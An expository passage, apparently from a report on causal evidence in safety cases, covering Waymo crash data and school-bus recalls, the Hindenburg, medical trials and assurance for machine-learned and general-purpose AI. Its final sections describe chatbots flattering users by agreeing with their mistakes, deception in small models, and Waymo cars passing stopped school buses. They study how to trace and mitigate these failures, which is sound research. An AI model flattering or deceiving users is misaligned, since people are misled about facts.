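*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examines possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix faults, but at such low failure rates this also takes an impractical amount of testing. Another is to run several separately written versions of a program and multiply their failure probabilities. As with the two door sensors, this works only if the failures are independent, and demonstrating independence at these rates would take as long as testing a single version.

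Evidence of mechanism is also limited. Littlewood and Strigini considered good development practice, mathematical proof and experience with similar products, and found that none of them could justify a figure of one failure in a billion hours, so even if a program were that reliable, nobody could know it in advance.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are perhaps the best current case for outcome evidence, because crashes are much more common than failures of flight control and a fleet covers many miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes comparisons with human drivers in the same areas. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

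| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation and cover only chance variation in Waymo's own count. Even at the top of its interval, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 85% below the human rate.

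The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the serious crash rate in cities where Waymo had no serious crashes. In Los Angeles, Waymo drove 67.1 million miles, so the bound is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes on average over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's chart shows a 100% reduction for both cities. The company does not yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

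The human crash rates are uncertain. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this figure was based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.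 For injury crashes the overall reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers on the roads where they have driven. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, points out that a driverless car is often empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Cars with passengers may also travel at different times and on different routes from empty cars, which complicates this correction.

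Jang's figures concern how often a crash injures someone, so they don't mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage in crashes per mile disappears. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer because the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. It is also a causal argument, because airbag deployment is an outcome that the suspected cause cannot affect.

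The types of crash give further hints. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. One would expect this if the difference came mainly from how the cars drive, since a car has less control over the driver behind it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo attributes this largely to the way its cars detect and respond to vehicles running red lights. That is plausible, but confirming it would require data on how often other vehicles ran red lights in front of Waymo cars and what the cars did, in addition to crash counts.

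### When the record stops applying

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. Extending it to a snowy city or to motorways requires a reason to think that whatever prevents crashes now will still work there. The same crash rate could result from braking early or mostly from keeping to quiet streets. Ice would matter a great deal in the first case, and motorways would matter more in the second.

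The design also changes over time, and Waymo pools all its software releases, partly because dividing the miles would leave too few for each. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was covering about 50 million a quarter. About 14 million miles (3 divided by 0.21) without a serious crash would be enough to show that a new release has fewer of them than human drivers, and the fleet could cover that distance in about four weeks. Showing by counting alone that the release is no worse than the pooled record would require some 270 million miles without a serious crash. That would take about 16 months, by which time the release would probably have been replaced.

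Waymo's crash record is the best outcome evidence in its field, but the company uses a safety case and a set of tests, rather than that record, to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough. It uses the record later to check the process.

Crash statistics can change with how the cars are used, even if the driving stays the same. If Waymo finds more customers and its cars spend less time empty, a larger share of crashes will probably injure someone. Changes in reporting rules can also affect the statistics. Waymo (2025) reports that a new federal rule in June 2025 dropped some minor collisions from the required reports but kept others of similar severity, depending on which vehicle struck the other. Waymo then stopped comparing its crashes that caused any property damage with those of human drivers, because no figures for human drivers left out the same collisions.

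A clean safety record can be weak evidence when the dangerous situation hasn't occurred. Pumfrey notes that the Titanic's sister ship, the Olympic, had a virtually identical hull and made over 500 Atlantic crossings before she retired in 1935. By the 3/n rule, 500 crossings without sinking show only that the risk was below about 1 in 170 per crossing. The Titanic could float with her first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened a fifth. We can't learn from the Olympic's record whether she could survive such damage unless we know whether she ever suffered it. Her owners also added an inner skin and higher bulkheads after the Titanic sank, so most of her crossings were evidence about a different design.

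### The Hindenburg fire

Evidence of mechanism can also mislead. The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937 and burned in about 34 seconds. The American inquiry concluded that hydrogen had leaked near the stern and that an electrical discharge had probably ignited it.

Pumfrey retells the accident as a lesson in reassessing safety after a design change, but he adopts a different explanation from Addison Bain, a former engineer on the Space Shuttle programme, who thought the fire began in the airship's fabric skin. The Zeppelin company had given the skin a new coating that contained aluminium powder, iron oxide and flammable cellulose compounds. Non-conducting cords held the fabric to the metal frame. In Bain's account, when the crew dropped the mooring ropes, the charge on the frame flowed to the ground but the charge on the fabric stayed.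 A spark then ran along the fabric and lit it, and the hydrogen burned only after the heat had burst the gas cells.

Bain's evidence for this included witness reports of yellow or orange flames, whereas burning hydrogen is almost colourless. Photographs show the ship still level with much of it on fire, so the gas was apparently still holding it up. In a laboratory, a discharge along the surface of the fabric ignited it almost at once. Pumfrey adds that a later Zeppelin had a bronze coating and conductive cords, which suggested to him that the company had found the real cause and kept quiet about it.

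The physicist A. J. Dessler and two colleagues rejected this theory in *The Hindenburg Fire: Hydrogen or Incendiary Paint?* (2005), mainly because such fabric burns too slowly. At the rate samples of it burn, a fire in the skin alone would have taken about 40 hours to consume the ship. The colour of the flames doesn't rule out hydrogen, because a hydrogen fire glows orange when other materials burn in it.

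The objection about speed is hard to answer, and hydrogen still better explains why the fire spread so fast. Bain could still be right about how the spark arose, since a spark between the fabric and the frame could also have lit leaking hydrogen. His laboratory tests showed that a step in his causal chain was possible, but not that the chain was fast enough to destroy the ship in half a minute, and a mechanism has to account for the size and speed of an effect as well as its direction.

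The dispute affects the choice of countermeasure. A less flammable coating might have saved the ship if the coating fuelled the fire. If hydrogen fuelled it, the obvious remedy was helium, which the company had wanted but could not get from the United States. Whichever was the fuel, conductive cords would have helped if the spark came from the charged fabric, but not if lightning struck the ship. An engineer who can't tell which mechanism is right can still look for a causal step that the rival explanations share.

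### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Philosophers of medicine have had a similar debate. *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) argues that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the outcome depends on the supposed cause and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution in 1847. Deaths from childbed fever fell sharply, but many doctors rejected his explanation, which lacked an accepted mechanism until germ theory provided one.

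The example can also count against the thesis. Semmelweis was right that handwashing saved lives, and more patients died while doctors waited for a mechanism. Critics such as Jeremy Howick point to other treatments that doctors adopted before anyone knew how they worked. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still don't fully understand how they work. Randomised trials established that lithium prevents relapses in bipolar disorder, although its mechanism remains uncertain.

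Patients have also died because doctors relied on evidence of mechanism. After a heart attack, irregular heartbeats are a sign of a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a randomised trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (Echt et al., 1991). In the terms of a safety case, the countermeasure had its intended effect at the point of intervention but made the harm more likely by another path.

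Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a good trial can provide by ruling out chance and other explanations. This answers the lithium counterexample but concedes most of the critics' point, since a trial alone can then be enough. Evidence that some mechanism exists would also not satisfy someone reviewing a safety case, who needs to know where a countermeasure acts and which design changes would disable it.

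Safety engineers also rarely have evidence as good as a randomised trial. Nobody randomly assigned Waymo's trips to driverless cars and human drivers, so researchers have to correct for differences in roads, reporting and empty seats one at a time. Software may also change every few weeks, whereas the chemical in a lithium tablet stays the same for decades.

Even a drug that never changes can reach new patients. Aspirin had been in use for over 80 years when, in the early 1980s, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Its long record in adults had not revealed the risk. But researchers found the link by comparing children who had taken aspirin with children who had not, and warnings followed before anyone had explained the mechanism.

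## Machine-learned components in vehicles and medicine

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network gives mostly correct answers on example data. Carmakers can put a neural network in a car without being able to explain how it recognises a pedestrian, much as doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. Engineers can still trace a causal chain that runs through such a network, but they lack several things that made the chain easy to trace in the train door example.

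Machine-learned components lack a detailed specification. A tester can check the requirement "prevent the train from moving while the doors are not locked" for every combination of switch positions. By contrast, Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how much of the person may be hidden and how many images in a row the network may get wrong. Nobody can list the correct answer for every possible image, so training examples take the place of the specification.

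Engineers also have no list of component failures on which to base an FMEA of a neural network. Its weights don't wear out or stick, and it can miss a pedestrian even when the computer runs it correctly. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than a malfunction. The causes lie in the data the developers collected, how they trained the network and the conditions in which people use the car.

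### From an umbrella to a collision

The following hypothetical chain uses Burton's terms for its first five links. An insufficiency is a weakness in the trained network, and a triggering condition is an input that exposes that weakness.

| Link | What happens | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The training images show hardly anyone under an umbrella at dusk | Add such images and train the network again |
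| Insufficiency | The network relies too much on the outline of the head and shoulders | Change the training so that the network also uses other features, such as legs |
| Triggering condition | A woman with a low umbrella steps out between parked cars at dusk | Don't operate the car there at dusk |
| Error | The network reports no pedestrian in ten images in a row | Compare its output with radar data |
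| Failure | The car keeps going | Fit an emergency brake that doesn't depend on the network |
| Accident | The car hits her | Drive more slowly |

Suppose she appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. The network processes ten images a second, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Ignoring other delays, it needs about 5 metres to stop. During ten missed images it travels 8.3 metres, which leaves too little room, and it hits her at about 15 km/h. The car can afford eight missed images but not nine:

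8 × 0.83 + 5.0 ≈ 11.6 metres

9 × 0.83 + 5.0 ≈ 12.5 metres

At 20 km/h it could tolerate 17. Driving more slowly would therefore prevent this collision without improving the network. The calculation also turns a vague requirement into a testable one, at least for this speed and distance.

Better detection doesn't always prevent a collision. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. When somebody appears very close to a car, even instant detection may leave too little distance to stop. More training images wouldn't help in that case, but a lower speed near schools might.

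### Burton's four kinds of evidence

Burton's model lets analysts work in both directions, as they do with FMEA and fault trees. They can start from a possible insufficiency and ask what it could lead to, or start from a failure found in testing and look for its cause. He then divides the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

1. Tests of the whole system measure how often it fails.
2. Tests of the network look for particular insufficiencies, such as sensitivity to noise in the image.
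3. Measures during operation catch some of the network's errors. Their "diagnostic coverage" is the proportion they catch.
4. Measures during design, such as better training data, make insufficiencies less likely.

For the first category, testers calculate a failure rate λ and compare it with an acceptance criterion AC, the lowest tolerable probability that the system behaves as required:

λ = failures / tests

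1 − λ > AC

This works only if the test scenes resemble those on the road. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network fails in 5% of scenes with umbrellas at dusk and in 0.01% of all others. If such scenes make up 1% of real driving, the true failure rate is about 6 in 10,000. But if they make up only 0.1% of the tests, the measured rate is about 1.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the true one. Burton notes that nobody can fully know the real distribution of scenes for automated driving, so he does not think the first category will normally be enough.

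Whether errors cluster matters as much as how many there are. If the network missed a person in 5% of images and every miss were independent, the probability of nine misses in a row would be about 2 in a trillion. But if the umbrella causes the misses, it is still there in the next image, so the network is likely to miss the person again. This is a common cause failure, like the frozen aircraft sensors, but it affects successive images instead of separate components. Burton also distinguishes sporadic errors, which a later processing step may filter out, from consecutive ones, which are harder to detect.

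He works through part of an analysis for a pedestrian detector. These are some of its rows, in simplified form.

| Error | Insufficiency | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The network copes badly with unfamiliar scenes | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Missed pedestrian | Tiny changes to the image change the answer | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates of how much change the network tolerates |
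| Wrong type of object | The network copes badly with unfamiliar scenes | Balanced training set | None |
| False alarm | Conditions differ from those in training | None | Detection of inputs unlike the training data |

Each row pairs a countermeasure with an insufficiency, and Burton also gives a cause and a metric for most measures. This is much closer to demonstrated mitigation than "pedestrian detector tested, see report". But the metric can still fail to show whether the countermeasure worked. The metric for the balanced training set is how well the data cover a model of the operating conditions. A developer could achieve full coverage and still have a network that misses the woman with the umbrella, because coverage measures the images, not what the network learned from them.

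A more direct check applies the counterfactual test to training. The developers train the network with and without the new umbrella images, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each version misses such people. They should repeat this several times, because two training runs on identical data can produce different networks. If misses become rarer only with the new images, the developers have good evidence of where the countermeasure acts, even though they can't explain how the weights produce the improvement.

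Burton gives no experimental results. He says engineers will have to establish the links from causes to failures through judgement and statistical correlation. He calls the inference from the evidence to the system's real performance a "leap of faith" that they should make as small as possible. He also expects that for many applications a convincing argument will be impossible without restricting where the system may operate.

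### A parking system that estimates its own reliability

Restricting operation requires knowing which conditions matter. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives these conditions from hazards. Its example is a car that drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space, using a neural network to detect obstacles. The car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving.

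The first step is to list what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and the broad conditions this depends on. The next is to build a causal chain around a hazard, here the failure to detect an object, with the events that lead to it on one side and its consequences on the other. Detection depends on conditions such as rain, fog, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed, while braking afterwards depends on speed and the road surface. Fault tree analysis traces the causes further back. Each condition is then divided into measurable categories, so that heavy rain means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour.

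They convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables leading to it. While the car is driving, the program enters the current conditions into the network and calculates the probability that a statement such as "the detector is reliable" is true.

As an invented example, suppose the detector is reliable in 99% of dry situations and 90% of rainy ones, and it rains a fifth of the time. An ordinary safety case might cite the average, about 97%. The program would report 90% when it rains, which is more useful for setting the car's speed.

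The confidence score also accounts for the training data, the testing and the network's own uncertainty. The program estimates that uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. The scores support particular items of evidence in the safety argument, at the assurance claim points that Hawkins and colleagues proposed.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a prototype and ran it in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it produced confidence scores as the weather changed. They do not report whether low scores coincided with missed pedestrians or whether the car had fewer collisions. Experts supply most of the initial probabilities, though simulation data can refine them.

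The refined operating limits also need checking. The paper lists rules learned from simulations, and two of them conflict. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another permits speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is below 1.84 centimetres an hour. A car at 60 km/h in light rain is therefore both inside and outside the limits. A reviewer who knows the causal chain would notice the problem, because driving faster can't make a pedestrian easier to avoid.

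Even if the scores were correct, a safety case would have to show that the car slowed down or stopped in time when they fell. The analysts also choose the conditions in the model. If the woman opened her umbrella against the sun on a dry, bright day, all the listed conditions would be favourable. Only the estimate of the network's own uncertainty might then reveal the problem, and it may miss it because a network can be consistently wrong.

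### Two safety cases organised in different ways

Some developers use a single network for the whole driving task, which makes the chain even harder to trace. The British company Wayve trains one to turn sensor data into driving actions, without separate programs for perception and planning. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety case template to this system. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, an extension of Claims-Arguments-Evidence in which writers record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be wrong.

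The template divides the claim that the vehicle is safe into requirements, testing and monitoring after release, and then into 15 stages of work. Each stage has claims about people, tools, methods, materials and the organisation, and about how well each of these was measured, which makes at least 150 smaller arguments in total. For example, the test planners' CVs and a check of their qualifications support the claim that suitable people planned the tests.

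Such claims matter, but the argument isn't structured around hazards. Causal analysis appears mainly in the part on incidents, where STPA and related methods help explain what went wrong, and hazard analysis appears again when the developers assess a change. The rule that every claim in a safety argument must have a direct role in the causal chain would move most of the published parts into a confidence argument. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that causal pathways to hazards in AI systems are often indirect and have many contributing factors. Their template aims to cover every activity that could affect safety. A reviewer could find all 150 arguments complete without learning how the car avoids hitting a person under an umbrella.

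*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) ties its arguments more closely to hazards. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions. The instructions introduce a new kind of cause, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it. The paper analyses SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator, in nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. One argument pattern claims that the system rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, and the other claims that it accepts safe ones.

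The second pattern also matters for safety, although Yu and colleagues justify it mainly by the need to reach the destination without penalty points in the simulator. A car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern, but it would also ignore a passenger shouting at it to stop. A countermeasure against dangerous instructions could thus create a new hazard, and reviewers can use the pair of patterns to look for it.

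The patterns identify the triggering condition and the required response, but not what in the model produces a refusal. SimLingo might refuse to reverse because it detects the person behind the car, or because the wording resembles instructions it learned to refuse. If the passenger phrased the instruction differently, the model would still protect the person only in the first case. Testers could tell the two cases apart by changing the wording and the scene separately.

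In the procedure for building the safety case, the writer finds a suitable item of evidence in the system's documents for each claim at the bottom of the argument. The procedure has no step for seeking evidence against the claim, which is another weakness because it invites confirmation bias. Yu and colleagues plan to add support for traceability.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses is a rare case in which public records include a cause in driverless software, a remedy and some of what happened next. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it anyway. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

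Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted on 10 December 2025. Its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the hazard arose from the combination of the existing rule and the new prediction software.

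Engineers identified the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritised clearing the way over waiting for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm extended. The update also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour.

This account is better than most claims of mitigation because it names a cause and a sensible place to intervene. Waymo could have reversed the change to the predictions, but a later change might have brought the error back. Changing the priorities should protect the children even when the car wrongly concludes that it is in the way. The report mentions "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests, so an outsider can't judge how well the remedy works.

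Other causes of the same hazard were the greater problem. The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents by late November. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it would stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as writing that five incidents followed a 5 November letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about its software updates. Some cars did not receive the remedy until 17 November, so those five incidents are weak evidence of whether it worked. School officials also pointed to at least three incidents after that date, according to The Washington Times (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*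 (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, reports that the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

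Even if the November remedy had worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this, because it makes the car wait for a bus with active signals, and a remote assistant had just told the car that there were none. A countermeasure on this causal path would have to address the assistant's answer, for example by requiring a second opinion when the car's own cameras detect a stop arm. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus, along with the causes and failure mechanisms of the incidents.

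On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the continuing violations. Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

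That is encouraging but hard to interpret. Schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and acts on it. The first event that Waymo traced to the faulty behaviour did not lead to a citation. Calculating a useful rate would also require the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested in December. Waymo's low overall crash rate can't settle the question either, because none of the violations described in the recall report caused a crash.

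A later Waymo recall shows that one description can cover two causal paths. Under certain conditions, Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Better priorities would not help a car that hasn't recognised the zone, so a safety argument would need a separate claim for each path.

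### Dangerous doses and lost skills

In medicine, a learned program often advises a doctor rather than acting by itself. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers trained it on hospital records by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that lead to a higher reward, here the patient's survival.

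Festor and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, began by using clinical opinion and published research to define four hazards, each a dangerous kind of treatment decision. They described each hazard as a scenario that a program could recognise in patient records. The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors in three of the scenarios, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage hazardous decisions and retrained the AI Clinician. The new version was safer by their measure and performed no worse overall.

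The countermeasure addresses a clear cause, since the old reward did not specifically discourage the hazardous decisions. But the researchers measured the improvement on the same kinds of decision that the new reward penalized, and the program treated no patients in the study. The result therefore shows that the program made fewer of those decisions, but not that patients would do better. The researchers also acknowledged that doctors may have had good reasons, missing from the records, for some doses that appeared hazardous. A filter that blocked the four kinds of decision would be easier to verify than a training penalty, which only makes them less likely, but neither would prevent a hazard that the clinicians had not listed.

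A doctor who can reject a program's bad advice is another countermeasure, but using the program may weaken this countermeasure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a program for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

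The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. It also didn't measure how often doctors notice growths that the program misses. But if the loss of skill is real, a safety engineer can't multiply the program's miss rate by the doctors' miss rate from before they had the program.

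## General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a single neural network that people use for thousands of different tasks. Its developers can measure how often it does something unwanted but usually can't explain what in the network produces the behaviour. They also discover many of its abilities only after training it, so they can't work out its hazards from a design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposed that developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

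Few published safety cases base that explanation on the model's internal mechanisms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies relevant to AI safety cases. About 40 explicitly used tests or other observations of behaviour as evidence. Only six explicitly used evidence about internal mechanisms, and another four did so implicitly.

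### From a failure to its root cause

Developers can often base a safety argument on the causes of failures without understanding the whole network. Lee and colleagues call this a root-cause argument. Developers describe the failures they have observed, list competing hypotheses about the cause, and run tests to distinguish between them. They then deploy a mitigation for the confirmed cause and check the result.

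In the paper's example, an AI system for managing risks keeps crashing after long use. Engineers suspect a memory leak (a program's failure to release memory it no longer needs), corrupted user data or overheating. Their tests confirm the leak, and the crashes stop after they update the memory management.

The end of the crashes is weak evidence by itself, because an update usually involves a restart and might also make the processor run cooler. The evidence would be stronger if memory use climbed before each crash and halving the available memory made the crashes come sooner, since neither overheating nor corrupted data would be expected to cause that pattern. Lee and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning relies on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias.

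The same argument can deal with a chatbot that flatters its users by agreeing with their mistakes, a failure that researchers call sycophancy. In this invented example, testers collect 1,000 factual questions that the chatbot normally answers correctly, such as what the capital of Australia is. When the user adds a wrong opinion, such as "I think it's Sydney", the chatbot agrees with the user on 300 of them. The developers consider three explanations:

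- The model repeats any answer that appears in the question.
- The model is unsure of the facts and treats the user's opinion as evidence.
- The model learned to agree during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.

| Test | Prediction | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the wrong answer to a quiz book instead of the user | If the model repeats any answer, it should make about 300 errors again | 60 errors |
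| Compare facts the model always gets right with facts it sometimes gets wrong | If it is unsure, it should agree with users much less often on the first group | 29% and 31% |
| Test a copy of the model saved before RLHF | If it learned to agree during RLHF, this copy should make far fewer errors | 70 errors |

The results suggest that RLHF is the main cause, although repetition may explain some of the errors. The developers therefore look for comparisons in which people preferred an agreeable wrong answer, correct them and repeat the RLHF. To check whether the correction itself reduces the errors, they also train a second copy after changing the same number of unrelated comparisons. The copy trained on the corrected comparisons makes 80 errors, and the second copy makes 290. They also test the corrected copy with users who are right, because a chatbot that contradicted everyone would also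 make few errors on the original questions.

This would be a demonstrated mitigation. It includes a cause (people's preference for agreeable answers), a point of intervention (RLHF) and evidence that the countermeasure works there. The 80 remaining errors belong under the claim about other paths to the hazard, and the test with users who are right checks for a new hazard. The developers still can't explain how the network's weights produce flattery, but they know that another round of RLHF with uncorrected comparisons might bring it back.

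Lee and colleagues' own case study uses outcome evidence and doesn't try out a root-cause argument. In the government pilot it covers, an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers of tenders. The claim is that the new process is no worse than the old one. In a trial with 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, a difference equivalent to less than one tender. The trial measured only agreement, so two reviewers who made the same mistake would count as consistent.

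### Looking inside the model

Researchers can use behavioural tests to trace a failure to a stage of training or to something in the user's message. Interpretability researchers try to trace it to particular activity inside the network, which would be more direct evidence of the mechanism.

In a small example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user had harmful intentions, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. They tested several explanations, including whether the model now represented the wrong answer as true. They traced the errors to internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can associate with a concept. Interactions between features for harm and refusal kept parts of the network from attending to the correct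 answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

This experiment applies the counterfactual test to a link inside the network. It was not meant to mitigate a hazard, and its questions were much simpler than ordinary conversations. Anthropic asks readers to treat such results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. But developers could use the same method on flattery. If suppressing a feature stopped the chatbot from agreeing with mistaken users, and the corrected RLHF weakened that same feature, the two kinds of evidence would support each other.

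Complete explanations are much harder to obtain. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly.

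A claim of mitigation requires an explanation of only the part of the causal chain on which the countermeasure acts, so it can be made long before a complete account of a frontier model is available. Lindsey sees a growing need for this narrower work because Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that call for root-cause analysis. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation influenced its decision.

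### Why a measured failure rate can fall

Developers can also reduce a failure without identifying its cause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included flattery, deception and claims that a given source doesn't support. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

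The agents' score was based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark, or standard test:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model resisted a user's mistaken opinion in 60% of cases before training and 84% afterwards, training would have closed 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6 of the gap to 100%. For each failure, the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

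For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost all the failures in simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues compared each model with its untrained version, so there is good evidence that the training caused the improvement.

There is less evidence about what caused the failures or what changed inside the models. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Such training could work whether the flattery came from RLHF, repetition or something else, so its success doesn't reveal the cause.

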